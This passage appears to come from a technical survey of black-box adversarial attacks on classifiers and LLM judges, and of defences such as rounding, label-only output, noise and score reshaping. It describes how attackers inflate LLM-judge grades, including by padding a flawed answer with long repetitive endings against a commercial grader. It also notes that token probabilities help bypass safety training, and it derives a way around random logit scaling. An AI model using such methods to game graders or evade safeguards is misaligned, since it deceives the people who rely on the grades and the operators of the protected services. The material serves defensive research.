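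Rewriting every answer in a plain style before grading worked much better. It reduced BITE's advantage from 2.2 points to 0.4 on AlpacaEval and from 2.4 to 0.1 on Arena-Hard. Part of this drop may come from grading the answers again, since an answer that got a high grade by luck would probably get a lower one the second time. Rewriting also requires an extra model call for every answer, and on Arena-Hard it lowered the average grade of honest answers from 6.09 to 5.45. Switching at random between three wordings of the judge's prompt was less effective and reduced BITE's gain from 3.1 points to 1.8.

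RobustJudge shows a similar trade-off between blocking attacks and treating honest answers properly. The table covers translations. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, or 66% in the test of structured formatting. For the three filters, the last column gives the share of honest answers they let through. For the other defences, it measures how well they preserved the judge's normal grades.

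| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal operation preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Split words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Filter improbable passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask another language model to detect attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Filter improbable texts | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Structured formatting | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Mark where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
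| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The language model detector had the best overall balance, but it still rejected a third of honest answers, so a school would need a person to check the rejected work. Warnings and markers had almost no effect, although they had stopped most of the attack texts in the résumé tests at Indeed. The two sets of tests used different models, tasks and attacks, so an operator would have to test them on their own judge. None of the attackers in RobustJudge adapted to the defence.

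An operator can sometimes defend against nearly empty answers by leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge compares only the answer and the reference. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted such answers from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic. On open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to know what was asked, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five replies lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining, which brought the rate close to zero.

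Cleaning the input helps only if the attack depends on unusual characters. When Li, Wu and Liu removed every string with special markers or suspicious words from their collection, the success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. The second drop was small because ordinary text such as "Okay," also worked on Qwen3-30B.

### A test on a commercial judge

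Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud, and its variant PAI-Judge Plus. Both return grades from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, along with an overall grade. The researchers could not see the models, prompts or defences behind them.

The researchers tried to raise the grades of one flawed answer. Five handwritten attacks and the standard version of PAIR hardly changed them. The researchers then had a small Qwen model revise the answer repeatedly, guided only by the returned grades, while keeping its errors. This did not reliably raise the grades either.

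The grades changed only when the researchers added long, repetitive and irrelevant endings to the revised answer. PAI-Judge's overall grade ranged from about 4 to 8 as the length changed. PAI-Judge Plus gave about 1 at 1,005 and 1,585 characters, but about 8 at 2,000. An attacker who sees the grades could try several lengths and submit the version with the highest grade, instead of guessing a length and risking a 1.

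One answer is not enough to establish how common this weakness is. Separating the effect of the endings from ordinary variation would also require repeated grades for each length. Li, Xu and colleagues shared their findings with the PAI team.

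## Does it help to round the scores or return only a label?

Rounding or hiding the scores slows most attacks but does not stop them. An attacker who receives rounded scores can make larger test changes. One who receives only labels can look for the point where the label changes and search from there. In 2018, a label-only attack that aimed for one particular wrong answer took a median of 2.7 million queries per picture. A 2026 attack that accepts any wrong answer takes fewer than 200 on average against a standard classifier. Other attackers prepare the whole attack on a different model and need no scores.

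### Rounded scores

Suppose the service rounds the margin of the earlier two-input model to one decimal. That model has a margin of 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5) and a gradient of (2, −1) everywhere. The attacker raises one input at a time and calculates the slopes from the rounded margins.

| Step | Reply at the start | With x₁ raised | With x₂ raised | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0, 0) |
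| 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | (2.5, 0) |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | (2, −1) |

Steps of 0.01 show no change. Steps of 0.04 show the effect of x₁ but not the weaker effect of x₂, and steps of 0.10 give the exact gradient with the same number of queries. Rounding to one decimal can distort the difference between two replies by up to 0.1, so the error in a slope is at most 0.1 divided by the step size.

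Larger steps work less well on a real classifier because its scores don't change linearly with the input. This is why, in tests by Qin and colleagues, NES failed more often with a larger smoothing size even with exact scores.

Rounding also hinders the attacker when the classifier is very confident. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of the original class is 7 higher than that of the other. The original class then has a probability of 0.9991, which a service that rounds to two decimals reports as 1.00. The reply stays at 1.00 until the attacker has reduced the difference between the logits to about 5.3. If no test change does that, every query returns the same number and the attacker can't tell which changes help. They can still switch to a label-only attack, which starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies.

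Square Attack makes large changes to the input, so rounding affects it only when an improvement is too small to change the rounded scores. The number of extra queries it then needs on a real classifier is uncertain, because researchers usually test interfaces that hide the scores entirely.

### Only the top scores

Hiding all but the top two scores does not hinder an untargeted attack, because the margin is the difference between those two scores. In the earlier cat example, the attacker needs the 0.70 for "cat" and the 0.20 for "dog", but not the score for "fox".

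A targeted attacker has a harder task because the class they want may not appear in the reply. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* solves this by starting from a picture of the target class. For example, the attack that made Google's service label a picture of skiers as a dog started from a picture of a dog.

1. The attacker takes a picture of the target class and moves its values just far enough that none differs from the original photograph by more than half the brightness range.
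2. They use NES to estimate which changes raise the target's score, and move the picture in that direction.
3. They tighten the limit slightly, which makes the picture more like the original. If the target drops out of the visible labels, they try a smaller move. If that fails too, they loosen the limit again and tighten it more slowly afterwards.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture is within the perturbation budget and the target is the top label.

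If the service returns only labels, the attacker can compute a substitute score. They submit 50 copies of the picture, each with a little random noise, and count how many get the target label. If 40 do, the score is 0.8. If a change to the picture raises the count to 45, the change has helped. When the service returns a ranked list of labels, a copy counts for more the higher the target label ranks. The attack uses 50 of these scores to estimate each gradient, so one step takes about 2,500 queries.

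The paper tested all three versions on Inception-v3 with a limit of 0.05. The costs below use Clarifai's lowest 2018 price.

| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | About $6,500 |

The last row comes from 100 pictures and the others from 1,000. Hiding all but one score multiplied the number of queries by about four, and hiding that score as well multiplied it by another 54.

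An attacker can also average the scores for noisy copies of an input to recover decimals that the service rounded away, if the noise is large enough to change some of the rounded scores.

### Following the decision boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced a simpler method, the Boundary Attack. It starts with a picture that already has a wrong label and gradually makes it more like the original. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, but a targeted attack needs a picture of the target class.

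At each step, the attacker makes a random sideways move that leaves the distance to the original input unchanged, then a small move towards the original. They keep the result only if the label is still wrong. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the moves.

On ResNet-50, this attack found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, but it took about 1.2 million queries per picture. Many of those queries went into refinements too small for a person to see. In one targeted example, the picture looked like the original to a human after about 10,000 queries.

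Brendel and his co-authors also attacked two Clarifai services, which recognise brands and celebrities. The services returned confidence scores, but the attack did not use them. The researchers found adversarial examples, though most needed much larger changes than those for the laboratory models, and some had slightly visible noise.

The Boundary Attack discards every move that brings back the original label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those discarded moves to work out where the boundary lies. Each round of the attack has three parts.

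1. **Bisection:** The attacker submits the midpoint between the original and the misclassified picture, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats this until they are very close to the boundary.
2. **Direction:** They submit copies with small random changes, 100 in the first round and more later. A change counts as +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if the original label returns. The average of the changes, multiplied by these signs, estimates the direction that leads away from the original class.
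3. **Jump:** They move in that direction, halving the distance until the label is wrong, and start the next round from there.

A simplified version works on the two-input model. The original is again (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.15.

| Query | Input | Purpose | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | Starting point | Wrong |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.5) | Bisection | Wrong |
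| 3 | (0.375, 0.5) | Bisection | Original |
| 4 | (0.313, 0.5) | Bisection | Wrong |
| 5 | (0.344, 0.5) | Bisection | Wrong |
| 6 | (0.364, 0.5) | Raise x₁ slightly | Original |
| 7 | (0.344, 0.52) | Raise x₂ slightly | Wrong |
| 8 | (0.244, 0.6) | Jump | Wrong |
| 9 | (0.372, 0.55) | Bisection | Wrong |

After query 5, the change to x₁ is 0.156, just over the budget. The results of queries 6 and 7 suggest that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ would help, so the attacker jumps in that direction. The attacker then moves halfway back to the original input, where the changes to x₁ and x₂ are 0.128 and 0.05, and succeeds there. The attack takes nine queries, compared with four for an attacker who sees the margin.

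Label-only attacks of this kind start from an image the model already mislabels, so researchers often measure how close they get to the original image. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested both attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value, as a share of the brightness range.

| Queries | Boundary, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
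|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.615 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.596 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.091 |

With the common limit of 0.05, the untargeted HopSkipJump attack would therefore need between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to succeed on half of the pictures. The targeted version would need more than 20,000.

### How much does hiding the scores cost an attacker?

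In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of attack on the same ImageNet classifier, using 50 pictures with a random target label for each. ECO is another score-based attack that searches without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 3,066 |
| NES | Scores | 10,213 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 12,625 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 69,509 |
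| NES, label-only version | Labels | Over 100,000 |

HopSkipJump needed only about 25% more queries than NES with scores. The comparison is rough because the perturbation limit was l2 for HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, and l-infinity for the other attacks.

The newest untargeted label-only attacks need fewer queries than recent papers still suggest. Dashtbani and colleagues write that label-only attacks require thousands of queries, while a strong score-based attack may need dozens. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the number for label-only attacks at up to tens of thousands.

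The newer attacks search over patterns of signs, much like SignHunter. Every value moves up or down by the same amount r, and the attacker looks for the pattern that changes the label at the smallest r. An early version, RayS, used bisection to measure that distance for each promising pattern. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of this work by comparing two patterns at the same r. In the two-input model with r = 0.15, lowering x₁ and raising x₂ changes the label, but lowering both does not. Two queries therefore show that the first pattern is better, without locating the boundary for either.

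Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improve the starting pattern by deriving it from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original picture, which requires no queries. They then flip neighbouring values with the same sign together. On 200 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 and a limit of 0.05, their attack succeeded on 97.5% within 1,000 queries, with a median of 36 queries. ADBA succeeded on 93.5%, with a median of 97. With up to 3,000 queries allowed, the new attack succeeded on every picture and averaged 180 queries.

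With the same classifier and limit, Square Attack averaged 74 queries and NES about 1,400. An untargeted attacker who can't see the scores may therefore need only two or three times as many queries as the best simple score-based attack. The new attack used fewer queries than NES without seeing any scores. The tests used different pictures, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues' results for older attacks deserve some caution. In their test, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of pictures with 5,000 queries. In the original test, it brought more than half of the pictures well within the same limit with that many queries, so the settings must have differed.

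Their attack had more difficulty with a larger model based on CLIP, a system that matches pictures with text, succeeding on 78.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries. They also tested commercial services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, and report that the attack typically needed 10 to 20 queries on these, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds.

Surrogate models help label-only attackers too. According to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), label-only search is difficult because the label gives no useful information until the input is near the decision boundary. Before then, the attacker can use a surrogate's gradient to choose a search direction. CISA, the strongest label-only attack in BlackboxBench, also combines a surrogate with the target's replies.

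### Why transfer attacks need no scores

Rounding or hiding the target's scores has no effect on a pure transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't use them. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model and submits only the finished image to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make mistakes on similar inputs. A label is enough to check whether the attack worked, and the attacker can try it without seeing any output.

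Zheng and colleagues tested combinations of transfer methods, and the best one succeeded 78.5% of the time on average in untargeted attacks with a limit of 0.03. The 17 target models included the surrogates themselves, which raises the average, and three models trained on adversarial examples, which lowers it.

An operator cannot rely on an unusual architecture for protection. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a type of transformer. Every model they examined was also vulnerable to examples made on other models from the same family.

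### Asking a language model to compare

Some language models accept pictures and return only text. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried asking such a model for a score. They altered a picture of a dog step by step and, after each step, asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that the picture contained a dog. The model almost always returned 0, 5 or 95. Small improvements did not change the answer, so an attacker could not detect them.

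The model was much better at comparing two pictures. The researchers showed it the current picture and a slightly altered one, and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog. They could check the answers against the model's logits, because Qwen's parameters are public. The model often failed to detect an improvement, which only slowed the search. It sometimes picked the worse picture, but mainly when the difference was small.

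Zhang and colleagues then ran Square Attack with these comparisons in place of scores. They used 57 ImageNet pictures and up to 1,000 queries, and let the attack change brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is 2.5 times the usual limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded if the model answered that the picture did not contain the original object. They also tried starting from adversarial examples made on three CLIP models. The last column shows an attack guided by token probabilities, which the model assigns to the possible next words of its reply.

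| Model | Comparisons alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then comparisons | Token probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | Unavailable |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | Unavailable |

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4, so these rates may not apply to current systems. For the models in the table that returned token probabilities, hiding those probabilities would have lowered the success rate considerably, but much less for an attacker with a good surrogate. On GPT-4o mini, attacks that started from transferred pictures succeeded 98.2% of the time with token probabilities and almost as often with comparisons.

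Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare pictures more reliably. The Qwen results fit this well, since the smallest model always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the two. Other results are less clear. The larger of two Llama models was fooled by only one more picture than the smaller, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted better than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

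This attack requires the attacker to be able to ask the model their own questions. If an operator fixes the prompt and returns only a grade, the attacker cannot ask for a comparison. A pairwise LLM judge is an exception because it is built to compare texts. An attacker who can submit both texts could enter two versions of the same essay and keep the winner.

### Token probabilities

Attackers have used token probabilities to find text that bypasses a model's safety training or makes it follow planted instructions. Access to these probabilities varies between providers and can vary between one provider's models. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues listed them as available for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but not for GPT-5 mini or any of the Claude models they tested. Anyone who runs a copy of a model with public parameters, such as Qwen or Llama, can read the probabilities directly.

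If a model's output is partly random, an attacker can estimate a hidden probability by submitting the same input many times and counting the answers. With a true probability of 0.70, 100 repetitions typically give an estimate within about 0.05. Reducing that error to 0.005 would take roughly 8,400 repetitions, so this method can detect large changes in the probability but is slow to measure small ones.

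### What honest users lose

When a model returns only a label, every user has to accept the provider's threshold. A children's forum may want to hide a comment that has a 30% chance of being abusive, while a news site may prefer to wait for 90%. They need the scores to set these thresholds themselves.

With only a label, users also can't sort cases by urgency. Suppose a malware scanner flags 500 files in a day and a security team has time to inspect 50. Scores would let the team start with the most suspicious files, or send the borderline ones to a person and block the rest automatically. If the scanner returns only "malicious", all 500 look the same. Outside researchers who audit a service face a similar problem, because the score can change a lot without changing the label.

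Rounding the scores causes fewer problems for legitimate users than returning only a label. For a forum that hides comments scoring above 0.8, the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 rarely matters. Rounding can be a problem, though, for a system that handles very many inputs and needs a strict threshold. If a scanner checks a million harmless files a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms. To reduce that number, the operator might need to distinguish a score of 0.996 from one of 0.9999, and rounding to two decimals turns both into 1.00.

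An operator can avoid much of this loss by giving different users different replies. A company's security staff can see full scores while the senders of emails and files see nothing. This is harder for a public service, where an attacker can open the same kind of account as an honest customer.

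## Does adding randomness to the scores stop the attacks?

Randomness makes many attacks fail, but attackers who adapt to it can regain much of their success. A score-based attacker compares two scores and acts on the difference, which is often tiny, so a little noise in each score can hide it. The noise also affects honest users, so the operator has to keep it small. An attacker can reduce the noise by submitting the same input several times and averaging the scores.

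### Where the noise goes in

In Random Noise Defense, Qin and colleagues add noise to the input. The service adds a random number to every colour value in a picture before passing it to the model. It draws new numbers for every query from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The user therefore gets the score of a slightly altered picture.

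Defenders can also add noise inside the model. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called features, to the next. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Nguyen, Lao and colleagues add noise to these features. Their analysis suggests that, for the same loss of accuracy, noise in the deeper layers protects better than noise in the input.

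Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, have the service add noise to all the probabilities, but only when the highest is below a threshold. They reason that an attack has to pass through a region where the model is unsure, while ordinary pictures rarely fall there. With a threshold of 0.3 and noise of 0.1, targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers almost never succeeded, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

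Untargeted attacks can avoid that threshold. In the earlier cat example, the highest probabilities in the four queries were 0.70, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.48, so the service would have returned every score unchanged. In Aithal and Li's untargeted tests on 100 ImageNet pictures, SimBA succeeded 96% of the time with a threshold of 0.3 and 0% at 0.4. Square Attack succeeded 38% of the time at 0.3 and 30% at 0.4.

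The fourth method, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number. Dashtbani and colleagues draw this number uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label never changes.

### How noise misleads the attacker

In the earlier two-input model, the margin rises by 2 per unit of x₁ and falls by 1 per unit of x₂. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each input, each margin has a typical error of 0.022, and the difference between two margins has a typical error of 0.032.

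An attacker can estimate the slope for x₁ by changing x₁ by 0.01 and dividing the difference between the two noisy scores by 0.01. The true slope is 2, but the typical error is 3.2, so the estimate has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. With a step of 0.1, the typical error falls to 0.32 and the sign is almost always right.

Qin and colleagues derive the same dependence for classifiers in general. The defense's effect depends on the ratio ν/μ, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the attacker's test change. When both were 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. An attacker can lower the ratio by making larger test changes but, as with rounded scores, changes that are too large give a poor estimate.

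In a random search, noise makes the attacker discard helpful changes and keep harmful ones. Qin and colleagues prove that the probability of such a mistake is at most

2L₀ν√d / |h|,

where h is the true change in the margin, d the number of inputs and L₀ a limit on how fast the margin can change. This is a weak guarantee. Fu and colleagues object that a defender needs a lower bound on the attacker's mistakes, and this is an upper bound.

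For noise in the features, Nguyen and colleagues find that the probability of a mistake increases with

(2ν/μ) · ‖∇_h L‖² / ‖∇_x L‖².

Here ν and μ are the variances of the two kinds of change. The fraction compares how strongly the margin L responds to the features h and to the input x. In measurements on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the fraction grew as the picture moved towards an adversarial example, so the noise should become more effective during the attack.

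### A worked example of scaling

Suppose a classifier has two classes and the original class's logit is 1 higher than the other's. The margin between their probabilities is 0.46. The attacker then finds a change to the input that reduces the logit gap to 0.8.

| Scale | Margin before the change | Margin after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 (no defence) | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9993 |

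The margin falls in every row, but the service draws a new scale for each query. If it draws 0.5 for the first picture and 10 for the second, the margin seems to rise from 0.24 to 0.9993, so the attacker discards the change to the picture.

One misleading reply can stall a random search for a long time, because the attacker compares every new picture with the lowest margin so far. If that margin is 0.24, the improved picture would need a scale below 0.625 to beat it. If the service draws the scale uniformly between 0.5 and 10, this happens in about 1.3% of queries. An attacker who knows about the defence could query the current picture again before each comparison, which would double the number of queries.

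### Results on ImageNet

Dashtbani and colleagues ran the ResNet-50 test described earlier with each of the four methods, again with up to 10,000 queries per picture. The table shows attack success rates and the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures.

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | NES | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | – |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 85.9% | 64.5% | 97.0% | 0.9 points |
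| Input noise, 0.02 | 75.5% | 52.2% | 83.8% | 2.1 points |
| Feature noise | 77.5% | 58.0% | 79.6% | 0.2 points |
| Logit noise | 87.8% | 76.5% | 78.4% | 2.2 points |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 59.6% | 24.5% | 57.8% | 0 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 48.5% | 21.4% | 56.9% | 0 |

The logit-noise row is meant to represent Boundary Defense, but Dashtbani and colleagues describe it as random noise added to the logits and mention no confidence threshold. Its results may therefore not reflect how well the original method performs.

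The widest scaling gives the best protection, but most of its replies contain little more than the label. The scale is above 10 in 99% of queries, and even a gap of 1 between the logits then gives a margin above 0.9999. Square Attack's successes took only 14 queries on average, which suggests that it mainly fooled pictures whose label flipped after its first large changes. In a test on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased its success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%.

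Scaling doesn't change the label, so it gives no protection against label-only attacks, the newest of which need few queries. Noise in the input or the features can help because it sometimes changes the label. Nguyen and colleagues tested a label-only attack called SignFlip on a ResNet-50 trained for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 20.5% with no defence, 85.5% with input noise and 82.5% with feature noise. Ordinary accuracy fell from 97.7% to 93.5% with input noise and 92.1% with feature noise.

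A second test gave similar results for scaling. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that Square Attack, limited to 1,000 queries, had a 59.8% success rate against ResNet-50 with scaling between 0.5 and 10. The two papers share an author, so this is not independent confirmation.

Results for input noise vary more. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries against classifiers protected by noise of 0.02. WideResNet-50 still classified 53.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 1.6% without the noise. MaxViT-T, a newer classifier, got 73.0% right, compared with 15.1% without the noise.

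Researchers also count successes differently. A noisy classifier may label the same picture wrongly once and correctly the next time. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's average output is wrong, while Qin and colleagues count it as successful when the returned margin falls below zero.

### The cost to honest users

Input noise causes mistakes even without an attack. Fu and colleagues tested three classifiers using only pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly without noise. Noise of 0.02 alone made the classifiers mislabel between 2.5% and 4.3% of these pictures.

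Scaling avoids these mistakes but makes the confidence less meaningful. When a well-calibrated classifier reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Dashtbani and colleagues measured it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
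| None | 2.7% |
| Logit noise | 2.6% |
| Feature noise | 2.7% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 3.0% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 4.5% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 4.0% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 4.5% |

They also report that on CIFAR-10, scaling by between 0.5 and 10 changed the scores less on average than the other random defences did. A good classifier is often almost certain on CIFAR-10 already, so a larger scale changes little. On ImageNet, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* used a different measure of distance and found that scaling changed the scores most, by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.26 for logit noise and 0.11 for input noise.

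Random scaling can also cause inconsistent decisions for users who set their own threshold. Suppose a scanner gives a file a 0.70 probability of being malware and a company blocks files above 0.80. If the service doubles the logits, the score becomes 0.84 and the company blocks the file, but it might accept the same file a minute later if the scale changes. With two classes, only a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decision at every scale.

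### Averaging over repeated queries

An attacker can submit the same picture several times and average the scores, which researchers call expectation over transformation. As with the random directions in NES, halving the typical error takes four times as many queries. In the model with two inputs, four repeats would reduce the slope's typical error from 3.2 to 1.6, and sixteen would reduce it to 0.8.

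Dashtbani and colleagues added averaging to Square Attack and tested it on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with ResNet-18.

| Defence | One query per picture | Five repeats | Ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
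| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

The attacker could take 1,000 steps in every column, so ten repeats per step raised the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000. In a separate test by the same researchers, attacks with 10,000 queries and no repeats succeeded 86.4% of the time against input noise of 0.01 and 56.4% of the time against scaling between 0.5 and 10. Ten repeats therefore seem to have been no better than searching for longer.

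In other tests that kept the total number of queries fixed, repeating queries did help Square Attack. With 1,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, Nguyen and colleagues found that ten repeats lowered accuracy under attack from 52.9% to 35.0% for input noise and from 54.5% to 37.3% for feature noise. With 10,000 queries on ImageNet and input noise of 0.02, Qin and colleagues found that ten repeats raised Square Attack's success rate from 64.7% to 82.9%. NES's success rate fell slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%, probably because the repeats left it fewer steps.

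In another test, Qin and colleagues used the best step size and number of repeats for each attack. Square Attack then succeeded on 89.9% of ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50 with input noise of 0.02. It needed an average of 82 queries per success, compared with 77 without the defence. The researchers also trained a version of the classifier on noisy pictures so that it could tolerate noise of 0.05. Square Attack still succeeded 85.4% of the time, and accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 74.9% to 71.2%.

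Other adaptations have been less useful against input noise. Fu and colleagues tried three versions of Square Attack that sometimes accept a worse picture or reverse the search direction. None lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 0.2 points more than the standard attack did. Aithal and Li tested Boundary Defense against larger query budgets and different step sizes, but not against averaging, so the near-zero attack success rates they report don't show whether it withstands averaging.

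Averaging works more slowly against scaling. In the example with two classes and scales between 0.5 and 10, the average margin settles at about 0.90 instead of the true 0.46. It still falls when the attacker makes progress, to about 0.87 for a logit gap of 0.8, but single replies vary so much that the attacker would need about 60 repeats of each picture to reduce the typical error to the size of that drop. Dashtbani and colleagues found that Square Attack with 100 repeats succeeded 74.1% of the time against this range of scales.

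An operator could try to prevent averaging by always adding the same noise to the scores for a given input. The attacker could then make copies of the picture, change one colour value in each by an invisible amount, and average their scores. Averaging would not remove a fixed distortion that is similar for all nearby pictures, but then the protection would no longer come from randomness.

### A ratio that scaling cannot hide

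When three or more probabilities are visible, an attacker can cancel the scale without averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues show in an appendix that a scale of m turns the ratio p_i/p_j into (p_i/p_j)^m, and use this to prove that the order of the classes stays the same. Taking logarithms gives

ln(p₁/p₂) = m(z₁ − z₂) and ln(p₁/p₃) = m(z₁ − z₃).

Dividing the first by the second removes m:

ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(p₁/p₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

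For logits of 3, 2 and 0, the result is always 1/3.

| Scale | Probabilities | ln(p₁/p₂) | ln(p₁/p₃) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 | 2 | 6 | 1/3 |

If a change to the picture moves the logits to 2.8, 2.2 and 0, the ratio falls to 0.21, whichever scales the service draws. The ratio reaches zero when the second class's logit equals the first's, so an attacker could use it instead of the margin, with one query per picture.

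This weakness follows from the formula, not from an experiment. The only adaptive attack Dashtbani and colleagues tried against scaling was averaging, so the success rate of a ratio-based attack is unknown. The ratio is also an imperfect guide, because it falls when the third class becomes less likely, even if the second is no closer to the first. If many classes are visible, the attacker could reduce this problem by replacing z₃ with the average of many logits, and the scale would still cancel.

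The attacker needs precise probabilities to calculate the ratio. At a scale of 2, rounding to two decimals would turn the third probability in the table into zero and make the calculation impossible. Scales in the hundreds can make that probability too small for the computer's number format. But Dashtbani and colleagues assume in their threat model that the service returns the scaled logits themselves. The attacker could then calculate the ratio even for the widest range.

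The ratio is unavailable if the service has only two classes or returns only the top two scores. An attacker would then have to average many replies or use the label alone.

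## Can scores be reshaped to mislead the attacker?

Reshaped scores can mislead an attacker who trusts them. A service can leave every label unchanged but alter the margin so that a step towards a wrong label looks like a failure. Averaging the replies to a repeated query helps against random noise but not against most of these defences, because they follow a fixed rule. However, an attacker who knows the rule may be able to undo it, and one who doesn't can still reverse direction whenever the search stalls. Label-only attacks still work because the labels are unchanged.

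### Turning the margin upside down

The first defence of this kind came from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, or AAA for short. It takes the margin L between the two highest logits and divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ, normally 6. The middle of the interval that contains L is

c = (⌊L/τ⌋ + 1/2) · τ,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The linear version of AAA then aims to report

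L′ = c − α(L − c), with α = 1,

which reflects the margin about the middle of its interval. The sine version aims to report

L′ = L − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(L − c)/τ)), with α = 0.7.

The table gives both results for the interval from 0 to 6.

| True margin | Linear version | Sine version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.40 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.36 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
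| 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.64 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.60 |

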